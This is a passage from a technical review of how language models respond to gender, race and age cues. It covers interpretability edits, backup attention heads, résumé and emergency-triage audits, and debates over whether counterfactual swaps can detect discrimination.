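and defined the fit as 1 minus the length of the error divided by the length of $v_{AB}$. Exact addition would give two weights of 1 and a fit of 1. The average fit was 0.646, compared with 0.443 for the better of the two single cues. For race and gender in Llama, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80. The internal change is therefore partly a sum of the single-cue changes, with roughly a third of its length unexplained.

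Two cues gave a better fit than one in all 6,185 cases, but a second adjustable weight can never make the best fit worse, so the evidence is the size of the improvement, about 0.2. Subtracting the same neutral conversation's activations from the other three sets also raises the fit. If all four sets were unrelated random numbers of the same size, this subtraction alone would produce a fit of about 0.18. The actual fit was 0.646, so most of it has another source.

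The activations may add up because of the conversations' topics rather than the demographic attributes, since the mixed conversation repeats the hints from both single-cue conversations. When Yan and colleagues tried to reconstruct the activation change in a mixed conversation from single-cue changes in a different conversation set with the same attributes, the fit fell to 0.095. If the model had a signal for "Black" or "female" that was the same in every conversation, the fit should have fallen less. The researchers acknowledge that their design does not separate an abstract representation of a group from the subject matter associated with it.

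### How the same answers can look additive and subadditive

Yan and colleagues measured the film lists in two ways. First, they turned the plot summaries of each list of five films into a vector and calculated the distance between two lists as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. This distance is 0 for identical lists and grows as the lists diverge. Second, they calculated a tag rate, the share of the five films that GPT-4o associated with a demographic group. A human annotator agreed with 93 percent of the tags for race, 83 percent for gender and 63 percent for age.

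| Outcome | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the neutral list | Is the joint distance the sum of the two separate distances? | No, it is 28 to 38 percent smaller (three models) |
| Tag rate for the first attribute | Does $Y(\text{both})-Y(A)-Y(B)+Y(\text{neither})$ differ from zero? | In 0 of 90 contrasts |
| Tag rate for the second attribute | The same | In 3 of 90 contrasts |
| Tag rates across pairs of groups | Does the effect of one attribute depend on the other? | In 12 of 405 contrasts |

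The gender cues look strongly subadditive on the distance measure but almost perfectly additive on the tag rates, for the same models and the same kind of request.

A distance has no sign, so distances alone can't show whether the effects of two cues add up. If one cue moves the recommendations toward action films and another moves them back by the same amount, their effects add up to zero. The joint distance is then zero, but the sum of the two separate distances is positive. The joint distance can also be smaller than the sum when the effects are unrelated, just as someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north ends up 5 km from the start, not 7.

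Cosine distance behaves more like a squared distance, and $3^2+4^2$ does equal $5^2$, so right angles alone do not explain Yan and colleagues' result. A more likely explanation is that any change in wording replaces a few films, whether or not the new words hint at a group. Let $a$ and $b$ be the true effects of the cues on the list, which add exactly, and let $F$ be the squared distance that unrelated changes of wording produce. Then, apart from a constant factor,

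$$D_A=|a|^2+F,\qquad D_B=|b|^2+F,\qquad D_{AB}=|a+b|^2+F$$

$$D_A+D_B-D_{AB}=F-2\,a\cdot b$$

If the cues push in unrelated directions, $a\cdot b$ is zero and the shortfall is $F$, just as it was the noise floor for flip rates. Suppose irrelevant rewording produces a distance of 0.10 and each cue adds 0.05. Each cue alone then gives 0.15, and both together give 0.20, not the 0.30 obtained by summing the two. The shortfall is 33 percent, in the middle of the reported range, even though the effects are additive. Yan and colleagues used a baseline of neutral answers to test whether a single cue had any effect, but their additivity test sums the raw distances.

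The error could go the other way for a label and a name. If "female" and "Keisha" shift an answer in the same direction, $a\cdot b$ is positive, and a squared distance can make additive cues look superadditive.

The tag rates are the better test because they keep the direction of each change. But a gender cue probably has little effect on how many films carry a racial tag, so the contrast for racial tags mostly tests whether a gender cue disturbs the effect of a racial cue, rather than whether the effects of two cues that influence the same outcome add up. With 50 conversations per cell, this contrast could also miss interactions of several percentage points.

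The 12 interactions that remained significant after correction come from three of the five models. In Llama, hinting that the user was Black instead of White raised the share of race-tagged films by 26 percentage points when the other hints were female and by 10 points when they were male. Yan and colleagues corrected separately within 45 groups of contrasts, so about two groups would be expected to contain a significant result by chance, and seven did. Some of the interactions are therefore probably real, but they do not form a consistent pattern across models.

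### Removing one attribute and keeping another

If two cues occupied separate directions, removing one direction should leave the other cue's effect intact. Yan and colleagues tested this in 18 settings, covering three models, every pair of attributes, and each attribute as the target. Tags for the targeted attribute fell significantly in seven settings, and the other attribute's tags stayed the same in only three of those.

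The edit worked most clearly in Mistral, where changing the gender direction lowered the share of gender-tagged films by 16.9 points and changed the share of race-tagged films by only 0.4 points. This was at $\alpha=5$, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. At $\alpha=1$, which removes the component exactly, the share of gender-tagged films fell by 0.9 points, a drop that was not significant. The experiment shows that Mistral's gender direction can influence gendered recommendations separately from racial ones, but not that the recommendations depended on that direction before the edit.

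Qwen3-8B showed little separation between race and age. Targeting race lowered race-tagged films by 13.0 points and age-tagged films by 10.4. Yan and colleagues had already subtracted the overlap between the two averaged directions, so that overlap cannot explain why both fell. Strong edits also change the recommendations more generally. At $\alpha=5$, only 39 to 59 percent of the recommended films matched the unedited model's, compared with 76 to 89 percent at $\alpha=1$.

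One of their checks is more relevant to labels. They built a second set of directions from conversations that state the user's demographic group, then removed these directions from conversations that only hint at it. The table shows how far removing the gender direction moved the films away from the gender-cued list when the conversation also hinted at age. Each figure is for the removal strength that worked best.

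| Model | Direction from hints | Direction from explicit statements |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.028 | 0.004 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.078 | 0.027 |

A direction learned from explicit statements has some effect on hints, which suggests that models represent the two in partly the same way. But the effects differ greatly in size, and because these figures are again distances, part of each effect could be general disruption.

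In hiring, a direction learned from one kind of cue transferred well to another. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models résumés that differed in race and gender and told them not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the models showed almost no bias. When the prompt added a real company's name and culture description, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of Black and female candidates.

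Karvonen and Marks then edited four open models of 12 to 27 billion parameters. They took race and gender directions from an existing set of invented decision scenarios, and shifted the activations to a neutral point instead of removing the component:

$$h' = h - (v^{\top}h - b)\,v$$

Here $b$ is the midpoint between the average positions of the male and female groups, and every candidate ends up there. Setting the component to zero isn't necessarily neutral, just as leaving the name blank in a prompt isn't. Zero had worked for two of the models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

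The edit, applied at every token and layer, brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Karvonen and Marks also tried removing the names and signalling race only through an alumni group, at Howard or Morehouse for Black candidates and at Georgetown or Emory for White ones. The models again favored the Black candidates, and the edit removed most of that gap using directions learned from other text. This is good evidence that names and college affiliations affect the decision partly through a shared signal of race. Nobody has run the equivalent test for gender with a label and a name. Karvonen and Marks also edited race and gender together, so their results don't isolate the effect of the gender direction.

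### Factual gender and stereotypes

A hospital would want a model to link "she" to Keisha without letting her gender bias its assessment of her chest pain. Whether an edit can remove the bias and keep that link depends on whether the model uses the same parts for both.

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, tested this with short prompts. In "The woman is nice, isn't", the continuation "she" follows from the meaning of "woman", which they call factual gender, while in "The nurse is nice, isn't", it follows only from a stereotype. They looked for the neurons that contributed most to stereotyped answers and set them to zero. The table gives the average probabilities for Llama-3.1-8B.

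| Neurons set to zero | Stereotyped answer (%) | Neutral answer to stereotype prompts (%) | Correct factual answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.7 | 3.4 | 91.5 |
| 10 | 63.6 | 10.0 | 90.1 |
| 50 | 47.0 | 29.2 | 79.9 |

Removing 50 neurons reduced stereotyped answers by 20.6 percentage points, mostly in favor of neutral words such as "they" and "person", and reduced correct factual answers by 11.6 points. Veloso and Schütze conclude that stereotypes and factual gender are severely entangled and that removing neurons is an unreliable way to reduce bias. Here too, which type of answer fell more depends on the scale. Stereotyped answers fell more in percentage points, but in log-odds calculated from these averages, factual answers fell by 1.00 and stereotyped answers by 0.86. The table therefore gives little reason to think that these neurons affect stereotypes in particular.

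Their study also comes closest to comparing labels and names inside a model. For each type of prompt, they extracted a circuit, the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 80 percent of the model's performance. One type identifies the person by an explicit word such as "woman" or "female", and another by a name such as Mary. They then tested each circuit on the other types of prompt. Circuits from name prompts transferred least well, so a model may handle names somewhat differently from other gender cues. However, the prompts never combine a label with a name. The model also only has to produce a word such as a pronoun, a gender or a name, so the circuits cannot show how either cue would affect a decision about a patient.

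Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with Gemma-2-9B. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent activations with a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The model matched names with genders or races, a task with right answers. It also matched 41 professions with genders or races, where an unequal split indicates a stereotype. Shan and Mueller then removed the 100 features per layer that contributed most to one task and measured the effect on the others.

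Removing the features for recognising a name's gender reduced gender bias in professions by 6.1 percent, and accuracy on names rose by 0.8 percent. The equivalent edit for race reduced bias by 34.2 percent and accuracy by 2.1 percent. The race result is evidence that an edit can reduce a stereotype with little loss of recognition accuracy. The gender result is much weaker evidence, because an edit that removes little bias can easily leave everything else unchanged. Nearly all professions kept the same level of gender bias, and the improvement came from a few, such as cook and CEO.

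The same method failed for education. Removing the features that contributed most to matching professions with degrees increased education bias by 75.5 percent, because the model began to assign a bachelor's degree to almost every job. Removing features chosen by correlation reduced the bias by about 31 percent.

The studies used different models, edited different units and chose them differently, so their conclusions need not conflict. Shan and Mueller removed the features that supposedly contributed most to recognising a name's gender, but the model recognised it as well as before. They report that many of the top features respond to formal or technical language, so these features may never have been essential. Other features may also have taken over after the removal.

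### Components that back each other up

Such a takeover is well documented in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task unrelated to bias. The model has to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary", which tests whether it can keep track of names. Earlier research had identified three attention heads that write the correct name into the output and eight backup heads that do little until the main three are removed.

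Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how the heads, individually and together, affect the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. This gap is 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

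Removing both groups halves the gap, while removing either one alone lowers it by about a tenth. The joint effect is superadditive, almost twice the sum of the single effects, because each group can compensate for much of the other's removal. Testing the groups separately would therefore suggest that neither matters much.

The backup heads compensate only when other components fail. After Gong and colleagues removed the main heads, the backup heads' direct contribution to the right answer rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers prevented this rise by freezing the backup heads at their original values, the gap fell by a further 0.57. In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) reproduced this conditional backup in GPT-2 small using a different method of measuring component effects.

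Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by removing the main heads and ranking the others by how much their effects increase. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best standard method they tested on the intact model.

Patching has the same problem as removal. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that a component's natural indirect effect also includes its interactions with other components. In 2×2 terms, patching one head while the others keep their values measures a simple effect, which can be quite different when the others change. In the same GPT-2 circuit, they found that components whose importance depends on others could seem irrelevant or more important than they are.

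A gender bias could go undetected in the same way. Suppose one group of attention heads carries "female" to the triage decision, another carries "Keisha", and either is enough to lower the rating. Removing only one group would leave the rating just as low, and a researcher who ran only that test would wrongly report that the model does not use that cue.

### Tracing a label and a name to the same decision

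The missing experiment would trace how "female" and "Keisha" each affect the same triage decision inside one model. It needs an open model with a measurable bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 is a candidate because its weights are public and it disadvantaged women in the triage audit, but it is far larger than the models in these studies.

The researchers would run each case in all four combinations of label and name and save the last token's activations $h$ at every layer. The internal counterpart of the interaction is

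$$J = h(f,F)-h(m,F)-h(f,M)+h(m,M)$$

If $J$ is close to zero up to a certain layer, the effects of the two cues are additive through that layer, and any interaction in the answer must arise later, perhaps only when the model converts its scores into a choice. If $J$ is already large in an early layer, either the model combines the cues there or $J$ reflects the apparent contradiction in "Keisha, male". Prompts with a neutral name would help distinguish these two explanations.

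The next step is to find one direction from prompts that contain only a label and another from prompts that contain only a name, then remove each separately at $\alpha=1$. If the two cues share a single signal, removing the label's direction should also eliminate most of the name's effect on the urgent rating, whereas that effect should remain if the cues have separate routes. The researchers would then remove both directions together, in case one route compensates for the loss of the other, and repeat every edit with random directions of the same strength. For each edit, they would measure the probability of an urgent rating in each of the four cells.

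## Whether removing one cue can show where a bias comes from

Audits often end by naming the source of a bias, as when Young and Matthews attributed DeepSeek's bias against women mainly to the gender label. "Source" can mean at least four things, and each requires different evidence.

| Meaning of "source" | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The text that triggers the bias | The word "female" lowers Keisha's rating | Change the word and rerun the prompt |
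| The internal component that carries it | Certain attention heads pass the effect of "female" on to the answer | Patch or remove activations |
| The learned association | The model connects chest pain in women with anxiety | Vary the complaint and history, and see where the gap appears |
| The training data behind it | The model learned this from medical notes that played down women's symptoms | Retrain a copy without those notes and compare |

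Changing the prompt directly tests only what triggers the bias. If Keisha's rating rises when "female" is changed to "male", the word affects the rating, but the model could have learned the association from old medical notes, from accurate statistics that it misapplies, or from later training in which developers rewarded certain answers.

Even for the trigger, the usual argument needs five premises:

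1. Only this cue was changed.
2. The output changed by more than noise.
3. The cue's effect does not depend on the other cues.
4. No other cue carries the same information.
5. The result holds for other prompts and models.

Therefore, this cue is the source of the bias.

Premises 1 and 2 support the conclusion that the cue made a difference in the prompts tested. Calling the cue *the* source of the bias also requires premises 3 and 4, and applying the result elsewhere requires premise 5.

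### One change, larger than noise

An edit that looks like a single change often makes several. Changing a name, for example, can change the age and class it suggests as well as the gender. An accidental example appears in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026), which compared two sentences to test whether the way a patient reached the hospital affects triage. In one, the patient came by private car "after recognizing his symptoms promptly", and in the other, by ambulance after delays in finding transport. The sentences differ in both the vehicle and the delay, and the first also adds a male pronoun to the record, even when the patient is a woman.

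The best safeguard is to claim only what the edit supports and to repeat the test with several wordings. If arriving by car has the same effect in ten differently worded sentences, a stray pronoun in one of them can't be the cause.

A change larger than the noise floor may still be unrelated to gender, because almost any rewording changes some borderline answers. The same-gender name swap described earlier is a useful control for this, and checking the direction of the changes also helps.

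The interactions described earlier show that a cue's effect can depend on which other cues are present, but the effect is still real. An audit can correctly report that the label lowers ratings for patients with women's names, even if the label has no effect for patients with men's names.

### Cues that remain in the text

The premise that no other cue carries the same information is the hardest to defend. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested it on anonymous résumés in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They generated 100 résumés for job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with one of four ethnic groups and with either women or men. For example, they used a robotics club and building custom PCs for men, and baking pastries for women. They made five variations of each combination for each résumé, which gave 4,000 résumés plus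 the 100 originals.

The 18 models could tell the groups apart almost perfectly. Their F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Tan and colleagues then removed the added sections one after another and asked Gemini 3 Flash to guess again.

| Sections in the résumé | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the four | 0.130 | 0.472 |
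| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |

Gender became clear only from several weak hints together. If an employer deleted the hobbies, the model could still guess the candidate's gender fairly well from the remaining hints.

A model that can infer gender from a résumé may not act on it. When the models scored candidates separately, résumés with male-associated entries ranked higher in all four ethnic groups, by about one place out of eight. When the models compared each résumé with its original version, the male-associated résumés ranked higher only among Chinese and Caucasian candidates. The scoring result differs from those of audits that used names, which found mostly small advantages for women.

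One possible reason is that a robotics club suggests useful skills as well as gender. Tan and colleagues point out that the ranking of the groups was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. They also ran a test in which only the stated language differed, and all four models still chose the Chinese-associated version most often. That test supports a real effect of ethnicity, but it can't test for an effect of gender because the languages carry no information about it. Some of the gender gap may therefore be a response to the activities themselves.

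A cue can also produce a gap between groups without revealing anyone's group. Zhang gave GPT-4o-mini 220 emergency records and added one of 32 details about the patient's circumstances, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. For about three quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different triage levels. The model rated patients as more urgent if they arrived by ambulance. In the hospital's records, White patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients who were equally ill, so Zhang infers that the model would favour White patients on average.

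Zhang's prompts also all stated the patient's gender and race. Swapping the race label would not have revealed the ambulance effect, because the ambulance stays in the record when the label changes. Swapping the gender label could likewise miss the effect of any detail that is more common in women's records than in men's. Some of these details carry medical information, though. A patient who left hospital less than two weeks ago, or who smokes daily, may need more urgent care, so a shift in the rating isn't always an error.

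### When writing style matters more than the name

Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, compared a name directly with a subtler cue, the user's writing style. They took 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. The women-associated version added hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", expressive adjectives, and "we" in place of "I". The men-associated version was more direct. Earlier linguistic studies had found each style's features to be more common in the language of the gender associated with it.

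Four models, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2 27B, tended to answer the women-associated requests with simpler text. GPT-4's replies were also less formal. On a scale where higher means more formal, its emails scored 60.2 for the women-associated style and 63.1 for the men-associated one.

Van Koevering and Field then crossed the two styles with a sign-off name by adding an instruction such as "Sign off as Mary" to each request, a 2×2 design like the one for label and name. The table gives the average reading ease of GPT-4's job applications, where a higher score means an easier text.

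| | Woman's name | Man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Women-associated style | 34.15 | 34.35 |
| Men-associated style | 31.02 | 30.36 |

Style changes the score by about 3.6 points, while the name changes it by about 0.2. An audit that swapped only the names would have found no gender effect here, even though a cue associated with gender affected every letter.

The study's abstract overstates the result when it says that names "produce none". In emails, the women-associated style shortened the average word by about 0.055 letters, while a woman's name lengthened it by about 0.045. Only the first difference was significant, though the two are almost the same size. Emails in the women-associated style were also 17 words shorter under a woman's name than under a man's, while the name made no difference to length in the men-associated style. Neither the name effect nor the interaction between name and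 style was significant, but without margins of error it is hard to know how large an effect the experiment could have missed.

It is also unclear whether the models respond to gender or to hedging. Reviewers rated the women-associated rewrites less realistic than the men-associated ones (3.35 versus 4.33 out of 5). Some rewrites also changed the kind of help requested. For example, "Let's compose an email together" invites a conversation, and the published reply begins with "I'd be happy to help you" before giving suggestions and a draft. If the scores cover the whole reply, friendly openings like this would make the reply look simpler and less formal even if the email were just as good.

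Van Koevering and Field argue that the models do more than mirror the user's style, because the formality of a request explained at most 8 percent of the variation in the formality of the replies. This is weak evidence against mirroring, since most of the variation comes from what people ask for. Even if the style effect were due entirely to mirroring, it could explain only a small share of the variation.

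The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the writing style and the gender of the sign-off name from the activations of Llama-3.2-3B. At layer 5, the probes identified the style with 98.8 percent accuracy and the name's gender with 71.7 percent. Some of this difference probably comes from averaging the activations over the whole prompt. Style affects words throughout a request, whereas the name is usually one or two tokens, so averaging dilutes its signal.

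Both probes were most accurate at layer 5. Van Koevering and Field take this as a sign of shared mechanisms, but they also suggest that the model stores style and name in largely separate directions. The matching layer doesn't establish either claim, since one layer can hold many unrelated signals. Comparing the two directions, or removing one and measuring the effect of the other, would be more informative.

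They also patched activations from the men-associated prompts into the women-associated ones. Patching the earliest layers caused the largest changes, but activations there still contain nearly the whole request, so this is much like giving the model the other prompt. They then steered the model by adding a style direction at layer 5. Adding a moderate amount made its writing more hesitant, but adding more produced gibberish. The direction therefore influences style, but it is not fully separate from whatever keeps the text coherent.

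### Necessary and sufficient cues

A cue is necessary for a biased answer if the answer would have been different without it. It is sufficient if it produces the biased answer by itself. Deleting a cue from a full prompt tests whether it is necessary, and adding it to a neutral prompt tests whether it is sufficient.

American discrimination law relies on a test of necessity. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2020 Supreme Court decision that describes testing for "but-for" causation by changing "one thing at a time" to see if the outcome changes.

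The test fails when cues are redundant, as it does when a model has backup components. If either "female" or "Keisha" is enough to lower a patient's rating, deleting only one of them won't change the rating.

Adding cues one at a time would detect the bias in this case, since each cue is sufficient by itself. With three cues, even both tests together can fail. Suppose a model lowers the rating whenever at least two of the label, the name and a pronoun are female. If all three are female, deleting any one leaves two, so the rating stays low. Adding any one to a neutral prompt does not lower the rating, so neither test would show that any of the three contributes.

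The résumé experiment shows how easily a sufficient cue can be mistaken for a necessary one. Tan and colleagues removed languages last, after every other cue was gone, and ethnicity F1 fell to 0.130. This shows that languages are sufficient for guessing ethnicity, but not that they are necessary. They probably aren't, since volunteering at a mosque or playing in a kompang ensemble (a Malay drumming group) is also a strong hint. The order matters for gender as well. Activities raised F1 by 0.300 and hobbies by only 0.119, but hobbies came last, when the model could already guess well.

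Testing every combination of $k$ cues takes $2^k$ versions of each case, which is 16 for four cues and 1,024 for ten. Researchers can start with fewer versions by removing all the suspected cues together. If the bias remains, another cue is responsible. If it disappears, they can restore the cues one at a time and in pairs.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) suggests a way to choose the pairs. The study adds pieces of context to triage cases and scores each pair of pieces by the number of cases that both change to the same wrong level. A pair with a high score may be redundant, but the score could also be high because the model tends to make the same mistake whatever context is added, so the pair still needs a joint test.

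### What deleting a cue can fix

A hospital that deletes the gender field from its records is assuming that the bias would not occur without the label. As with the invented models described earlier, deleting the field may remove all, some or none of the bias, depending on how the effects of the label and the name combine. If the two effects had been cancelling each other out, deleting the field could create a gap.

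If a template has no other signs of gender, deleting both cues makes the prompts identical, as with the blinded twins in the triage audit, so the result can't show the hospital what to expect from real notes. Those may still contain "she" or mention a previous pregnancy or a husband. A better test deletes the field from real or realistic notes, then swaps the remaining cues to see whether the rating still changes. Training a classifier to guess gender from what is left also helps. If the classifier succeeds, the model may be able to guess gender too, although that doesn't mean the model will treat women and men differently.

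Deleting cues can also remove useful information. Sex and age matter in many diagnoses, and arrival by ambulance may be informative about a patient's condition. Removing everything correlated with gender would leave very little to base a triage decision on.

Writing style can't simply be deleted, because it runs through the whole request. Van Koevering and Field discuss having a program rewrite users' prompts in a neutral style, but this would take extra computation and might override what users want. They prefer training models to suit a document's reader instead of the requester's style. This would address the difference in quality without anyone having to determine whether the model was responding to gender or to hedging.

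### Other prompts and other models

Few audits can support a general claim about where language models get their gender bias. In the résumé study, models from the same family often behaved differently, and larger models were not reliably fairer. For Indian and Malay candidates, even the direction of the gender gap depended on whether the models scored candidates or compared them directly.

However, many audits don't need to generalise that far. A hospital choosing a triage model wants to know how that model behaves on its own patients' records, with its own prompt. A narrow result is enough for this, as long as the test cases resemble the real ones and someone repeats the audit after each model update.

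Tan and colleagues did find some agreement among the 18 models' rankings of the eight groups, with values between 0.42 and 0.73 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Ethnicity accounts for most of that ranking, so this agreement is better evidence of a shared ethnic bias than of a shared gender bias.

### Whether gender can be swapped at all

A more fundamental objection is to the idea of changing someone's gender while keeping everything else the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that calling an action "discrimination" both describes and condemns it, so a counterfactual test alone can't detect discrimination. On this view, detecting it also requires an account of what the social category is and a moral theory of how people in it ought to be treated.

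Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, examine causal diagrams in which arrows lead from sex to its supposed effects. They use the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women were admitted. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. To isolate the direct effect of sex, analysts compare women and men who chose the same department. This comparison assumes modularity, meaning that one part of the diagram can change while the others continue to work as before.

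Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject that assumption. They compare being a woman to being Catholic. An individual Catholic may skip Sunday Mass, but Mass is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than an effect of it. In the same way, they argue, the expectation that mathematics is for men is part of what sex means in our society, so analysts who hold it fixed are no longer studying the category that people are worried about.

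In an example from Mossé and colleagues that is closer to an audit, a man and a woman attend job interviews with identical résumés and answers, both wearing skirts and makeup. Only their gender differs, but the comparison still seems a poor test of gender bias, because an employer may react to a man in a skirt for reasons that don't apply to a woman. The description "Keisha, 59-year-old male" raises a similar problem.

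Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that audits change a signal of the category, not the category itself. He borrows Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. A cape does not make anyone royal, but if a researcher gives a commoner a cape and a stick and people step aside, this is good evidence that they defer to Royals. The experiment can provide this evidence without explaining why the hierarchy exists or establishing whether it is unjust.

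This reply is even stronger for language models, because Keisha is an invented patient and the model receives only text. We can claim that changing one word changed the rating without relying on a theory of gender.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024), Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipated this kind of retreat. They agree that researchers can measure the effect of mere exposure to certain cues, but call this "just a different study" from one about perceiving race. In their view, perceiving someone's race affects how a person understands everything else about them. A prosecutor who believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may find a clean record more surprising in a Black defendant than in a White one. Two files with the same facts then mean different things to the prosecutor, and whether the prosecutor should treat them alike is a moral question.

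They also object to the word "interaction" because it suggests two separate meanings that later mix. This objection is weaker against the four-prompt design, where the interaction is a difference between measured outputs. That difference can be calculated even if the model never represents the label and the name separately.

The narrow claim about text therefore holds, but getting from "the word 'female' lowers the rating" to "the model discriminates against women" requires two more premises. One is the moral premise that the two patients should have received the same rating. This is often easy to defend in triage, because patients with the same symptoms and risks should wait the same time, except where sex is medically relevant.

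The other step is that the model responds to the word as a sign of gender. Mossé and colleagues' theory suggests a way to check this. They treat a social category as a summary of many more specific features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. "Red" explains a bird's pecking well if it pecks at objects of every shade of red, but poorly if it pecks only at crimson ones. For a language model, the specific features are the label, the name, the pronouns, the hobbies and the writing style. The more similar their effects, the better "gender" explains the model's behaviour.

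In hiring, labels, pronouns and names came fairly close to meeting this standard wherever the gap was more than a few percentage points. GPT-4's letters did not, because they changed with the writing style but hardly at all with the name. GPT-4 wrote simpler letters for people who hedge, which puts women at a disadvantage to the extent that they hedge more than men.
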